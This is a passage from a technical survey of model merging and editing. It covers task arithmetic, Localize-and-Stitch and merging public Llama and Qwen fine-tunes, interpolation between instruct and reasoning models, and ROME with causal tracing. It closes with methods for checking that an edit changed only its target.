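where γ′ equals γ divided, at each weight, by the number of tasks that selected that weight. Tasks that share a weight thus have their changes averaged, while every other selected change enters at full strength. The method needs no λ. It relies on a task's loss being sensitive to a small share of the weights, which is a fact about the shape of the landscape around the base model and not about the hull of the fine-tuned ones.

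| Method | 12 language tasks | 8 image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 81.1 | 90.5 |
| Plain average | 56.3 | 65.8 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | 62.6 | 69.2 |
| Task arithmetic, tuned λ | 67.5 | 70.1 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 75.9 | 79.9 |

Most pairs of masks overlapped by less than 5%. The exceptions were four sentiment tasks, whose changes to the shared weights had cosines near 1, so averaging those changes did little harm. He and colleagues also merged QNLI and MNLI models with masks of different sizes and found that performance fell as the masks overlapped more. But larger masks also change more weights, so this does not prove that overlap was the cause. Changes to separate weights can still interfere, as in the v·w·x example.

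The evidence for generative models was weaker. On three GPT2-XL models, Localize-and-Stitch averaged 36.7, compared with 34.4 for plain averaging and 41.1 for the separate models. Most of the gain over plain averaging came from one science test. On MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, even the specialised model scored 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so there was little skill to preserve.

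Later work selected the important weights during training rather than afterwards. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) produces sparse task vectors directly.

### Tests on current language models

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, asked whether merging public fine-tuned models could improve their base model in general. They collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and tested merged models on 16 benchmarks. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points, after merging all 12.

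| Method | How it combines the models | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (average single descendant) | – | −1.11 |
| Task arithmetic | Adds the task vectors | +1.02 |
| TIES | Drops small changes and those with a minority sign | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | Moves from the base towards the average, less far if the models disagree | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | Keeps each vector's main directions and sets them at right angles | −2.36 |
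| Iso-C | Gives all directions of the summed change equal strength | −5.36 |

Only a quarter of the individual descendants beat their base model, so the success of task arithmetic resembles that of a model soup, in which damage specific to one model partly cancels and shared improvements remain. For three of the four base models, the merged model also beat the best single descendant. TSV-Merge did badly even though it forces different models' directions to be at right angles, which is more evidence that right angles do not prevent interference. TSV-Merge and Iso-C also typically moved the weights by 100 to more than 300, compared with less than 50 for the other methods. Hitit and colleagues suspect that the models merged this way left the base model's basin. They tested only general benchmarks, so this does not show whether the merged models kept the descendants' special skills.

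Most merging methods use held-out data to choose the strength of each task vector, which restricts the result to weighted sums of those vectors. In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) questioned this restriction and used the same data to train the merged model's weights briefly. For a CLIP model and nine image tasks, this training raised average accuracy by 17.7 points when the initial merge used task arithmetic and by 9.1 points when it used TSV-Merge. They then split the weight change from training into a part that some weighted sum of task vectors could have produced and a part that none could. With task arithmetic, the part that a weighted sum could have produced lowered accuracy by 0.04 points on its own.

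With only one example per class, the training still beat the best weighted sum they could find. On the image tasks, even training the original base model on the held-out data beat task arithmetic, TIES and a third method, DARE, with tuned strengths, but merged models were a better starting point. Yang and colleagues also found better models without gradient descent, by adding one new direction to the task vectors and trying random points. The best points averaged 68.8%, against 65.1% for the best weighted sum, though the advantage vanished for one of the language models. Better combined models therefore lie near the merged one, but arithmetic on the task vectors cannot reach them.

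Theory only partly explains these results. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) analyses mathematically when task vectors work, but *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) still describes the reasons for merging's success as poorly understood.

### Between instruction and reasoning models

Interpolation is more reliable when two models do the same task in different ways. Developers often release one version of a model that answers directly and another that reasons at length first. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, from January 2026, tested mixtures of two such pairs on five sets of mathematics problems. One pair was the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B, and the other was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version of it trained on a DeepSeek reasoning model's outputs. In the table, length is the average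 number of tokens relative to the pair's reasoning model.

| Share of reasoning model | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Length | 7B pair accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 38% | 34.6% | – |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 36% | 52.0% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 53% | 57.6% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 73% | 66.2% | 69% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 100% | 67.3% | 100% |

The Qwen3 mixture with a share of 0.7 was more accurate than the reasoning model and wrote about a quarter less. Although the averages changed smoothly, the behaviour changed quite suddenly. The Qwen3 mixture reasoned at length in none of its answers at a share of 0.3, in 64% at 0.5, and in all of them at 0.7. The 7B pair changed less regularly. On the 2024 AIME competition, raising the share from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered its accuracy from 23.3% to 20.0% and made its answers more than four times as long. The 7B reasoning model had also moved unusually far from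 its starting point, according to Chen and colleagues' measurements.

The researchers also varied the reasoning model's share by question. In one version, they compared how confident the two original models were in a quick answer, and gave the reasoning model a larger share if both were unsure or if their confidence differed. For the Qwen3 pair, this reached 90.7% accuracy at 60% of the length. That is less than one point better than a fixed share of 0.7, so most of the accuracy gain came from interpolation itself, and the remaining benefit was shorter output.

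### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Averages and task vectors change a whole model, whereas ROME edits a single fact by changing one layer. Researchers usually justify the choice of layer by saying that the fact is stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could already complete correctly.

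To locate each fact, they used causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original hidden values in five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned:

tracing effect = [p(restored) − p(noised)] / [p(original) − p(noised)]

Next, they used ROME to insert a false answer at each of several layers and scored the edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

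rewrite score = [p(after) − p(before)] / [1 − p(before)]

A high tracing effect at a layer did not reliably predict a high rewrite score there, although it should if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

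Those percentages partly reflect ROME's high average rewrite score, which was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noised subject, which closely resembles the tracing procedure.

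Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. Tracing finds where a model carries a fact while processing a sentence, whereas editing finds which weights can change the answer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited weights. In 2024, He and colleagues still described the relation between location and editing as unclear.

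In their work, masks chosen by testing which weight changes improve a task produced better merged models than masks chosen by how far the weights had moved. Searching for a location helped in this case, but the search measured the effect of weight changes directly.

### Checking that an edit changed only its target

Hase and colleagues score side effects on neighbours of the edited subject. If an edit moves Paris to Italy, the model should still place Marseille in France. Their score compares the probability of the new false answer for the neighbour before and after the edit:

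neighbourhood score = 1 − |p(after) − p(before)| / (0.5 + |p(before) − 0.5|)

If the model's probability that Marseille is in Italy rises from 0.01 to 0.30, the score is 0.71. But if the model starts placing Marseille in Spain, the probability of Italy may not change and the score can stay at 1. A stricter check would compare the model's probabilities for all possible answers. It would also test rewordings and consequences of the edited fact, since Niu and colleagues found that ROME's edits often don't carry over to either.

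Researchers often check larger edits by measuring performance on a control task. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* requires edited models to keep at least 95% of their original control-task performance when they forget a task. A model that classifies 75.5% of ImageNet correctly could therefore lose 3.8 points, or about 1,900 of the 50,000 test images, and still meet the requirement. The total can also stay the same if the edit corrects as many answers as it breaks, so one should compare the original and edited models' answers question by question. Making random weight changes of the same size shows how much of the damage comes merely from moving the weights.

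The control task must also cover the abilities that the edit could harm. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned object detectors, which draw boxes around things in photographs, on narrow sets of objects. Accuracy on those objects rose, but the share of other objects that the detectors found fell by 5 to 63 points under a strict standard. Two training methods with identical accuracy on the target objects differed by 11.4 points on the others. Bui and colleagues could see these losses only because they tested objects outside the training set. They recovered some of the loss by interpolating a quarter of the way back to the pretrained model, which lowered accuracy on the target objects by at most 2.5 points.

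Edits meant to remove a skill need one more test, because they can suppress the skill without deleting it. One could retrain the edited model on a few examples of the skill, and do the same with a model that never had it. If the edited model learns the skill much faster, its weights probably still hold most of what the edit was supposed to remove.

Testing randomly chosen prompts can put an upper bound on how much else changed, though no finite set of tests can prove that nothing did. If none of n random prompts shows a change, then with 95% confidence the true share of changed prompts is below about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 prompts. This bound applies only to the population the prompts were drawn from. A thousand ordinary questions would probably include none about Marseille, so testing the neighbours of an edited fact requires a separate sample.
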